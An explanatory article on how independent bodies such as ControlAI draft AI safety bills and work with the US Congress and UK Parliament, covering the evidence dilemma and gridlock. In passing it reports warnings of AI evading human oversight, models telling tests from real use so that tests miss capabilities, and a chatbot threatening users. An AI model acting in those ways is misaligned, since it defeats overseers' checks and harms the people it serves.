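# Writing AI safety law before harm occurs: how independent bodies work with slow and polarised legislatures

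## What is government-facing AI safety policy work?

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could overpower or evade the state's security forces. The non-profit campaign group ControlAI had written the text, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government did not support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

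Government-facing AI safety policy work is the effort by independent bodies to get rules for advanced AI into law, usually before a serious harm forces legislators to act. An independent body is an organisation that advises on or drafts AI rules and is neither an AI developer nor part of the government of the day. The work consists of forecasting the harms that AI might cause, writing safety protocols against them, drafting bill text, and briefing the legislators who would vote on it.

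Most of the proposed rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and to frontier developers, the companies that train them. Because the most capable systems keep changing, drafters need a measurable way to define which ones are covered. A common measure is the amount of computation used in training. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a new government department would adjust that figure every year. A condition that brings a legal duty into force is called a trigger. Revenue, a demonstrated capability or a reported incident can also serve as triggers.

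### Harms and protocols

The forecasts mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The worry about weapons is that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear device they could not have built alone.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

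Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has warned of potential future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. Much of the argument over early legislation arises because officials can count attacks but can only project a loss of control. A legislature can either act on thin evidence or stay exposed to the risk while it waits, a choice that policy writers call the evidence dilemma.

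Legislators can make little use of a forecast until someone writes a safety protocol, a procedure that sets out what a developer should do in response. It might require a company to test a model before release, report incidents, or shut a model down under stated conditions. Some proposals add an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses or designates to check a developer's safety claims. How far these measures bind a company depends on the instrument that contains them.

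| Instrument | Who makes it | What happens if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature | Prosecution, fines or civil claims |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, using powers that a law grants | Penalties, within the limits of the parent law |
| Standard | A standards organisation or technical agency | Nothing, unless a law, regulation or contract requires compliance |
| Voluntary commitment | The company itself | Criticism |

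A single bill can involve several of these. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would define the criminal offences in the act itself, with prison terms of up to life. It would leave the precautions that developers must take during training to regulations, which a minister can amend faster than Parliament can pass a new act. A company could not escape conviction for intentional development by showing that it had followed a voluntary code.

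The weakness of voluntary commitments comes up often in Parliament. In an exchange reproduced by the monitoring site Westminster Brief, an MP asked a minister to replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards, and the minister pointed first to existing regulations that cover AI "at the point of use". Such rules govern how a bank or hospital, for example, uses a system. Independent bodies mostly want duties that apply earlier, while the developer is training and testing the model.

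The level of government also matters in the United States. States pass their own AI laws, but Congress can preempt them, meaning it can override them with a federal law on the same subject.

### The bodies that do the work

American groups choose their legal form largely by how much they want to lobby. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide written for Congress, explains the two main categories, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may not take part in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of its activities. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity, but its donors generally get no deduction.

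The definition of lobbying covers contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. It generally does not cover nonpartisan research, testimony that a committee has officially requested, or contact with an agency about matters other than legislation. So a research charity can publish a study of testing methods and present it at a hearing by official invitation without using any of its lobbying allowance, but asking a senator to introduce a bill based on the study would use some.

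By default the size of that allowance is vague. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guidance explains that the agency considers all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers spend on lobbying. Charities other than churches and private foundations can instead choose a numerical test, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The limit starts at 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, and the percentage falls in steps after that. A charity that spends $3 million a year could spend $300,000 of it on lobbying. The limit is capped at $1 million whatever the charity's size, and the IRS taxes any excess at 25%. Only a quarter of the allowance can go on appeals to the general public. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this test. Private foundations, which fund other groups' work, face a stricter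 rule. The Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces taxes any lobbying expenditure of their own.

An advocacy organisation openly presses for particular laws. The Center for AI Policy, an American example, lists its output on its *CAIP work* page. In 2024 and 2025 it published a complete bill, held briefings for congressional staff, commented on agencies' draft guidance and ran a tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency services. It also endorsed candidates for Congress, which a 501(c)(3) organisation may not do. British charities face a comparable restriction. They may campaign for a change in the law that serves their charitable purpose, but they may not exist for a political purpose or support a party.

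Lawyers at legal institutes, such as the Institute for Law & AI, work out whether a proposal would survive in court and which agency already has the power to carry it out. In the United States, these institutes are often charities, so the law limits how much they can lobby.

Governments also appoint outside experts. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology, as a peer reminded the House of Lords in a debate republished by Westminster Brief. Her committee proposed that experiments on human embryos should stop at 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, according to a January 2026 speech republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Peers who want early AI rules cite the case because the limit was set before scientists could reach it. Such a committee reports directly to ministers, but ministers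 choose its members and its question, and can set aside its recommendations.

A statutory adviser is harder to ignore, because an act of the legislature creates it and defines its role. The UK's Climate Change Committee, set up under the Climate Change Act 2008, reports to Parliament on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must respond. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, but both belong to government departments, so neither counts as an independent body.

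### How a bill passes in the US Congress

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, but anyone can write one. Members' offices usually get help from their chamber's nonpartisan drafting lawyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). An outside group can save them much of this work by providing model legislation, which is complete bill text that a member can adopt or adapt. ControlAI has shared a draft with offices in both parties, its founder wrote (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Having text ready also matters because there may be only a short period, which political scientists call a policy window, when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

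Some members first publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment. Outsiders can probably get a definition or a trigger changed most easily at this stage, because no one has yet committed to the wording.

After introduction, the bill goes to a committee. Its sponsors look for colleagues to add their names, and outside groups help by endorsing the bill and approaching other offices. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair decides which ones get any attention. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses give short oral statements and submit longer written ones. Groups without an invitation can still suggest questions to members. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Outside groups can offer amendment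 text to any member. The chair may also bring an entirely new draft to the markup, and a group that spent months on the earlier version then has to start again.

In the House, party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. This suits proposals with support in both parties. Other bills need only a simple majority, but the leadership largely controls the terms on which they are considered.

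Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Supporters must file a motion for cloture, which limits further debate and usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Only then can the bill get a final vote, which takes a simple majority. A bill with 55 committed supporters can therefore fail without a final vote, so an outside group that wants a law needs allies in both parties unless one party holds 60 seats. One way around this is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, such as the yearly defence authorisation, because Senate amendments can usually be on a different subject from the bill they amend.

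Both chambers have to pass identical text. They may trade amendments or appoint a joint conference committee to negotiate, and provisions that an outside group fought for can drop out at this stage with little public debate. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each stage or actor that can stop a bill alone is called a veto point. A bill also lapses at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The superintelligence bills that reached the House and Senate in late September 2026 had until 3 January 2027 to pass.

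### How a bill passes in the UK Parliament

The British process has fewer formal obstacles. UK Parliament's *Bill stages* lists a first reading without debate, a second reading on general principles, committee and report stages for amendments, and a third reading at which the House decides whether to agree the bill. The other House then repeats these stages, and royal assent makes the bill law. No stage needs a 60% majority. Who introduced the bill matters most, because the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons.

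A minister introduces a government bill with the support of a department's lawyers and, normally, a majority to pass it. Outsiders can respond to any consultation before the bill appears and can brief members ahead of second reading. After second reading, the bill usually goes to a public bill committee, which accepts written evidence from anyone and can hear witnesses, according to UK Parliament guidance. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, submitted written evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An outside group can also draft an amendment and find an MP to propose it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group did this with Sobel on the same bill. The amendment sought a last-resort power for ministers to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

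A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill but gets far less time. The Hansard Society (2022) counts thirteen Fridays a session in the Commons, or about 65 hours. Twenty MPs win priority in a lottery. Others can do as Sobel did and use the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a ten-minute speech in favour of a proposed bill. The MP does not need a full text at that point, and many such bills never have one, so a group can help by supplying it.

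Opponents can then talk until time runs out, and a single objection can block a bill that has not been debated by the end of the day's main business. The committee usually cannot call witnesses, so outside experts don't get the formal hearing they would have on a government bill. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts more than 2,500 such bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law, including only five that started under the Ten Minute Rule.

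MPs keep introducing private members' bills partly because a bill can prompt the government to act even if it does not pass. In 2018 a single MP's objection blocked a bill to criminalise upskirting (taking photographs under someone's clothes without consent). The government then introduced its own legislation.

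## Should lawmakers act before the harm has happened?

The British government outlawed upskirting after people had suffered from it, and many safety laws begin that way. Independent bodies that work on AI want legislators to act sooner, at least against irreversible harms. But a law written in advance relies on a forecast that may be wrong.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute the evidence dilemma to AI capabilities changing faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed. Governments commissioned this review of the science after a summit in 2023, and experts from more than 30 countries advised on it. It makes no policy recommendations.

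Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of cybersecurity problems and of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting may produce less evidence than legislators hope. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests could miss a dangerous capability.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described an older version of the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In one of his examples, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee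 the air pollution.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He did not conclude that control is hopeless, but Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma and skip the remedies. For a legislator, those remedies point towards rules that are easy to reverse.

Regulators have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with most air pollutants. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent operators built in several layers of precaution, and with hazardous scientific research, which public funders can pause. They struggled when scientists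 had only just discovered how the harm occurred, when the harm depended heavily on how people used the technology, or when the technology was hard to define. The article lists AI among the hard-to-define technologies. If that is right, a rule against a specific route to harm, such as help with making a pathogen, is more likely to work than a rule about AI in general.

### What counts as evidence

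In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. He then asked three academic and policy leaders to advise him on what the state should do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose central argument is that evidence includes more than observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. Legislators can also use simulations, adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparisons with earlier technologies.

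The main comparisons are with the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other, although researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. He was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial.

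Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was uncertain. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, a one-line warning on packets, came only in 1966. Energy companies' researchers modelled global warming well from the 1960s to the 1980s, while the industry publicly stressed doubt. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessors could have brought such evidence to policymakers earlier.

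These cases support different conclusions. Smokers were already dying when the companies hid their research, so the tobacco case supports compulsory disclosure more than it supports acting before any harm. Fossil fuels are a better example of a forecast that deserved action, but climate modellers could rely on physics that scientists had understood for a century. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a future model will behave. The internet case shows that early choices are hard to undo, but not that legislators in the 1970s would have chosen the right security rules.

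Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about the parallels. They do not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and they argue neither for nor against any particular bill. Most of their advice, which later informed a California law, is about ways to get more evidence, such as disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### The case for waiting

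In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes perhaps the fullest case against early legislation. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central authority can gather the scattered knowledge it would need to write the best rule. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and Dickinson asks why anyone should expect legislators to do better with generative AI. He warns that when legislators write their guesses into statute, their errors become law.

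Such errors are hard to remove, because repeal faces the same obstacles as enactment and agencies are slow to revise their rules. One assumption in AI policy has already aged quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that frontier regulation assumes scale is the main driver of capability, which made training computation a reasonable trigger. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer could gain a dangerous capability that way without crossing a threshold based on the initial training run.

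Dickinson also expects large companies to benefit from the rules meant to restrain them. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to capture their regulators because they have more at stake than the public and more resources for lobbying. AI companies also have most of the technical knowledge. Even without capture, small firms may be unable to afford an expensive approval process, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, acknowledges. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) raises the risk that companies will move to places with weaker rules.

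His last argument is that much of the necessary law already exists. Fraud and negligence are unlawful whatever tool someone uses, and courts can deal with machines that nobody fully understands. They can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of fault. They can also presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only through negligence. A court let owners of Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly proceed with a lawsuit even though their expert could not identify the exact software fault.

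Other critics have narrower complaints. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector, and he doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on "recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves the process of building AI). He asks whether such a ban would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to rely on existing regulation until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computing. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates for the most extreme risks because, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

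### Replies to the critics

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence.

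They do not expect companies to supply that evidence unprompted. Microsoft never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986.

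This is the most persuasive of the replies, but it gives little help to campaigners who want a ban, such as ControlAI, because Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding may justify delaying substantive rules. They also call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That seems fair for registering a model, but independent risk assessments take more money and access.

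In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but reject waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. They would defer work on a risk only when they expect warning of it. This approach relies on AI capabilities advancing without large jumps and on safety research keeping pace.

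Under existing law, courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, as in Dickinson's examples of defamation, defective products and deceptive web design. These harms produce many separate cases, so judges can adjust the law as they go. A catastrophe would not give them that series of cases, and few defendants could pay for the damage. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about the 1988 internet case, in which the courts punished the student but could not fix the network.

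Most small firms would be exempt. *Certified Safe* proposes to cover only the largest projects of the largest companies, and to subsidise small entrants from fees. The threshold has to be kept up to date, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would gradually catch smaller developers. The US superintelligence bill includes a yearly adjustment meant to deal with this, though it also gives large companies something to lobby about every year.

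The evidence that regulation need not slow innovation is weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a regulatory "sandbox" in finance, a scheme in which firms apply to test products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital at all. But these firms volunteered and gained easier access to a regulator, so their results are little guide to how compulsory duties would affect companies that don't want them.

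### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500bn and, if the threat is real, has a 2% chance of happening each year. A law would cut that risk by 40% and cost $1bn a year. Legislators can pass it now or wait three years for better evidence.

If the threat is real, the law saves an expected 0.02 × 0.40 × $500bn = $4bn a year, so passing it now saves $12bn over the three years and costs $3bn. If the threat is not real, the law saves nothing and still costs $3bn. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. Acting now is worthwhile if 12*p* is greater than 3, or *p* is greater than 25%. (If the catastrophe can happen only once, the figure is closer to 26%.) The length of the delay doesn't change the 25% threshold because it multiplies the savings and the costs equally.

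| Change to one input | Yearly saving if the threat is real | Acting now pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $4bn | 25% |
| The catastrophe costs $5,000bn | $40bn | 2.5% |
| The yearly chance is 1% | $2bn | 50% |
| The law prevents 10% of the risk | $1bn | Never pays |
| The law costs $3bn a year | $4bn | 75% |

People who fear human extinction put the loss far above $500bn, so for them even a small *p* justifies acting. Dickinson would question the 40% and the $1bn, because he expects early rules to miss their target and suppress products not yet invented. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p*. But legislators have to vote, and anyone who accepts the other figures and still prefers to wait is treating *p* as 25% or less.

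The simple version also assumes that legislators can correct a mistake after three years. Much of the argument about early legislation is about which mistake is harder to undo, passing a mistaken law or waiting too long. Suppose that a mistaken law stays on the books for another ten years, at $1bn a year. Acting now then gains $9bn if the threat is real and loses $13bn if it is not, and the threshold rises to 59%. Now suppose instead that legislators can easily repeal the law, but that after three years the industry is so entrenched that a new law would prevent only 20% of the risk for the following decade. Waiting would then cost a further $20bn if the threat is real, and the threshold falls to about 9%.

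Process rules look attractive because they are cheap. A reporting duty that cost $100m a year and prevented 40% of the risk would be worth having if *p* were above 2.5%. But it would probably prevent much less. If it prevented 4%, the threshold would be back at 25%, and the case for the duty would depend on the value of what legislators learned from it.

### Three laws and their timing

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a classic example of a law passed after people had died. Federal officials drafted an early version with help from academic lawyers, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced it in June 1933. Congress had still not passed a bill by the autumn of 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than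 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration's legal ground for seizing the product was that the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. The deaths affected its content as well as its timing, because it was only after them that legislators added the duty to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The years of drafting were still useful because they meant Congress had a bill ready to which it could attach the new clause.

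Congress acted earlier on genetic discrimination. In October 1995 advisers to the Human Genome Project and a national breast cancer initiative published recommendations for stopping health insurers from using genetic test results against people. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill that December. Few cases had been documented at the time, although in 2001 the federal employment regulator sued a railway for secretly testing its workers.

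The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act still took more than twelve years to become law. The Senate passed versions by 95–0 in 2003 and 98–0 in 2005, but business groups opposed them and House leaders never held a vote. The House passed the bill 420–3 in April 2007, after control of the chamber changed. One senator's objections then held it up for months. The Senate approved a revised text 95–0 on 24 April 2008, the House agreed 414–1 on 1 May, and President George W. Bush signed it on 21 May.

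Several things made early action possible. Legislators could adapt familiar civil rights law, and the act left out life, disability and long-term care insurance. Some patients were also already avoiding genetic tests because they feared how insurers or employers would use the results, so a law could help them at once, even if the discrimination never became common. Drafters of AI rules can rarely promise such an immediate benefit.

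British policy on embryo research began with a visible warning, the birth in July 1978 of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Ministers appointed Mary Warnock's committee in July 1982, and it reported in July 1984. It recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research, roughly when the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears. Three of the sixteen members opposed embryo research altogether.

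Early legislation could easily have stopped embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238–66 for the second reading of Enoch Powell's private member's bill, which would have done so, and it failed only because its opponents used up the time available. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and supporters of research began to campaign. In November 1989 the government introduced a bill that its own lawyers had drafted. Peers backed continued research by 234–80 in February 1990 and MPs did so by 364–193 in April. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent on 1 November 1990.

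So Parliament legislated twelve years after the first birth, with five years of voluntary licensing to learn from. It was also regulating research in a small number of laboratories, the kind of activity that *Social Control of Technological Risks* found easiest to control. The 14-day limit is easy to check, and for decades it barely restricted scientists because they could not grow embryos for that long. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, but they have far more money at stake than embryologists did, and nobody has found an equivalent limit for AI.

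The 1990 act ran into the trouble that Dickinson predicts. It defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists might create an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks, because the government controlled the parliamentary timetable and both Houses wanted the ban. In 2003 the country's highest court decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos after all.

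## Why are national legislatures slow and divided on AI?

AI bills rarely have the kind of support that Parliament's cloning ban had. In the United States, the 118th Congress (2023–24) passed no stand-alone law regulating AI developers. Members of the 119th, which ends in January 2027, have introduced dozens of AI bills, but Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026. The law firm's list is selective, and Congress also puts AI provisions into larger laws such as the yearly defence authorisation, so this is only a rough count.

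The one enacted bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request. Legislators could meet the victims, some of whom were still at school, and the House passed the bill 409–2. Two other bills on Steptoe's list had passed one chamber. One would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the other is a children's online safety package that covers chatbots. All three respond to harms people have already suffered. None of the frontier safety bills had become law by early December 2026.

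The four main explanations for the delay are the number of people who can stop a bill, the distance between the parties, the shortage of time and staff, and rivalry among committees.

### Veto points

In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that overrides a veto or ends a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging Senate debate to prevent a vote. A simple majority is usually not enough, so he expects gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

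His model places the president and every legislator on a single line from left to right. Each of them prefers whichever option is closer to their own position. They then act in a fixed order, which Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out in four steps:

1. The median legislator, who has equal numbers on either side, proposes a bill or accepts existing law.
2. The senator whose vote would complete the three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate.
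3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the legislator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority decides whether to override.

As an invented example, let 0 mean no federal rules on AI and 100 mean very strict ones, with existing law at 20. The median senator wants 60. Counting from the strictest senator, the 60th wants 40 and the 67th wants 30. The president wants 10, so he vetoes anything stricter than existing law. The 67th senator will support a bill as strict as 40, because 40 is no further from 30 than existing law is. So the median senator has to settle for 40.

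Suppose that existing law is at 30. The 67th senator has what she wants and won't vote to override a veto, so no stricter bill can pass even though most senators want one. Weakening the law can be just as hard, because 41 senators can block that too. If the 41st-strictest senator wants 70, a law anywhere between 30 and 70 is stuck. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval, and Congress can pass less when it is wider.

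Magazinnik uses family leave as an example. Congress passed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992 but could not override President George H. W. Bush's vetoes. Bill Clinton signed a similar bill within weeks of taking office in 1993.

In the model, passing modest rules first can block stricter ones later. If existing law were at 5, the 67th senator, whose own position is 30, would accept a bill as strict as 55, because anything between 5 and 55 is closer to her position than existing law. But if Congress first passed a weak law that moved policy to 30, she would reject anything stricter. By the same logic, the cheap reporting duties that Casper and colleagues recommend would help campaigners only if the resulting evidence changed senators' minds.

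But a small shift in one senator's position can allow a large change in the law. If existing law were at 20 and a serious incident moved the 67th senator from 30 to 40, she would accept a law at 60, the median senator's preferred position.

The model leaves out parties and interest groups and assumes that any legislator can offer amendments. It also assumes that legislators' views fit on one left–right line, which is doubtful for AI.

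### The votes needed from January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, starting in January. They will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with them (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). By 4 December they had won 260 House seats (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*) and Republicans had 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December. Republicans are the favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

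The table assumes that every member votes and that all the Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House by simple majority | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Pass the House by the fast procedure | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

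Stevenson wrote that an override would need 31 House Republicans, because the estimate at the time was 259 House Democrats. Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. An override is harder in the Senate, where it needs 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. In the House it would need 30, about 17% of the party's representatives if Republicans win both runoffs.

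Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological centre. If so, a bill with enough votes to end a filibuster might also be close to having enough to override a veto. But Republicans who vote for a bill may still refuse to override a president of their own party.

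Democrats could change the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) describes their disagreement about whether to do it. Binder doubts they will, because President Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

Trump has said he will become "Mr Veto" but also that he expects to make deals eventually, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be 'Mr Veto'*. The threat of a veto can change a bill, because legislators may weaken the text to avoid one. His administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates. AI bills will therefore probably need support from both parties or a place in a must-pass bill, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

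### Party polarisation

Political scientists usually measure polarisation with DW-NOMINATE, a method that uses only recorded votes. It places legislators who often vote together close to each other on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) measures the gap between the parties by subtracting the average Democratic score from the average Republican score.

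The ideological gap between the parties in the US Congress has grown over fifty years. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) compares the Congress of 1971–72 with that of 2021–22, using scores that are higher for more conservative members. The average House Democrat moved from about −0.31 to −0.38 and the average House Republican from 0.25 to nearly 0.51, widening the gap from 0.56 to 0.89. In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative House Democrat. There has been no such overlap in the House since 2002.

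The political scientist Kyle Saunders writes in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes* that the current Congress has the widest gap between the parties since records began in 1789, although he cautions that comparisons across centuries are uncertain. Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis think the standard method of measuring polarisation understates it. Members on the far left or right sometimes vote against their own party's bills because they want the bills to go further, and the method wrongly classifies them as moderates (University of Chicago, *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*).

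A simpler measure is the share of votes on which most Democrats oppose most Republicans. In 2025 it reached 85.3%, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). But much of the increase came from Senate votes on Trump's nominees, who often need two votes, one to end debate and one to confirm. Saunders puts the Senate's share at 93.5%. Combining that with Roll Call's totals gives roughly 70% for the House, down from 76% in 2017, according to Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024). So the 2025 record does not mean that ordinary legislation suddenly became more partisan, although the House figure has risen over the long term, from 27% in 1972.

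Polarisation slows bills by moving the 60th and 67th senators further from the median, which widens the gridlock interval. It also gives the minority party a reason to oppose bills it doesn't much mind. Saunders cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that when either party could win the next election, the minority gains by denying the majority any success.

The difference matters to anyone drafting a bill. If Republicans think a testing requirement is too strict, a weaker version may win them over. If they only want to deny Democrats a victory, changing the text won't help, though a Republican lead sponsor might.

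Even so, most laws pass with votes from both parties. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee looked at every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that recent ones had nearly as much cross-party support as those of the 1970s. Over about thirty years, majority parties had clear successes without minority support on only 10 (4%) of the 254 priorities the researchers identified, according to the University of Maryland.

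The study covers only enacted laws, so it can't show that compromise is as easy as it used to be. Congress may be giving up on more subjects. But the 4% figure is a strong argument against relying on one party, even one with 260 House seats.

### Time and staff

Even a bill that nobody strongly opposes needs floor time, and the Senate spends much of its floor time on nominations. Roll Call counted 577 party-line votes that Senate Republicans won in 2025, of which 338 were on nominees. The House's problem was that it held few votes. By late October 2025 it had held 282 recorded votes, the fewest in any non-pandemic year since 1991, while the Senate had held more than 580, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes Hit 48-Year High While House Hangs Back From DC* (2025).

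Disputes unrelated to a bill can also delay it. In April 2025 a few House Republicans wanted to let new parents vote by proxy. They joined Democrats to defeat a resolution setting the terms of debate, and the House cancelled its work for the rest of the week.

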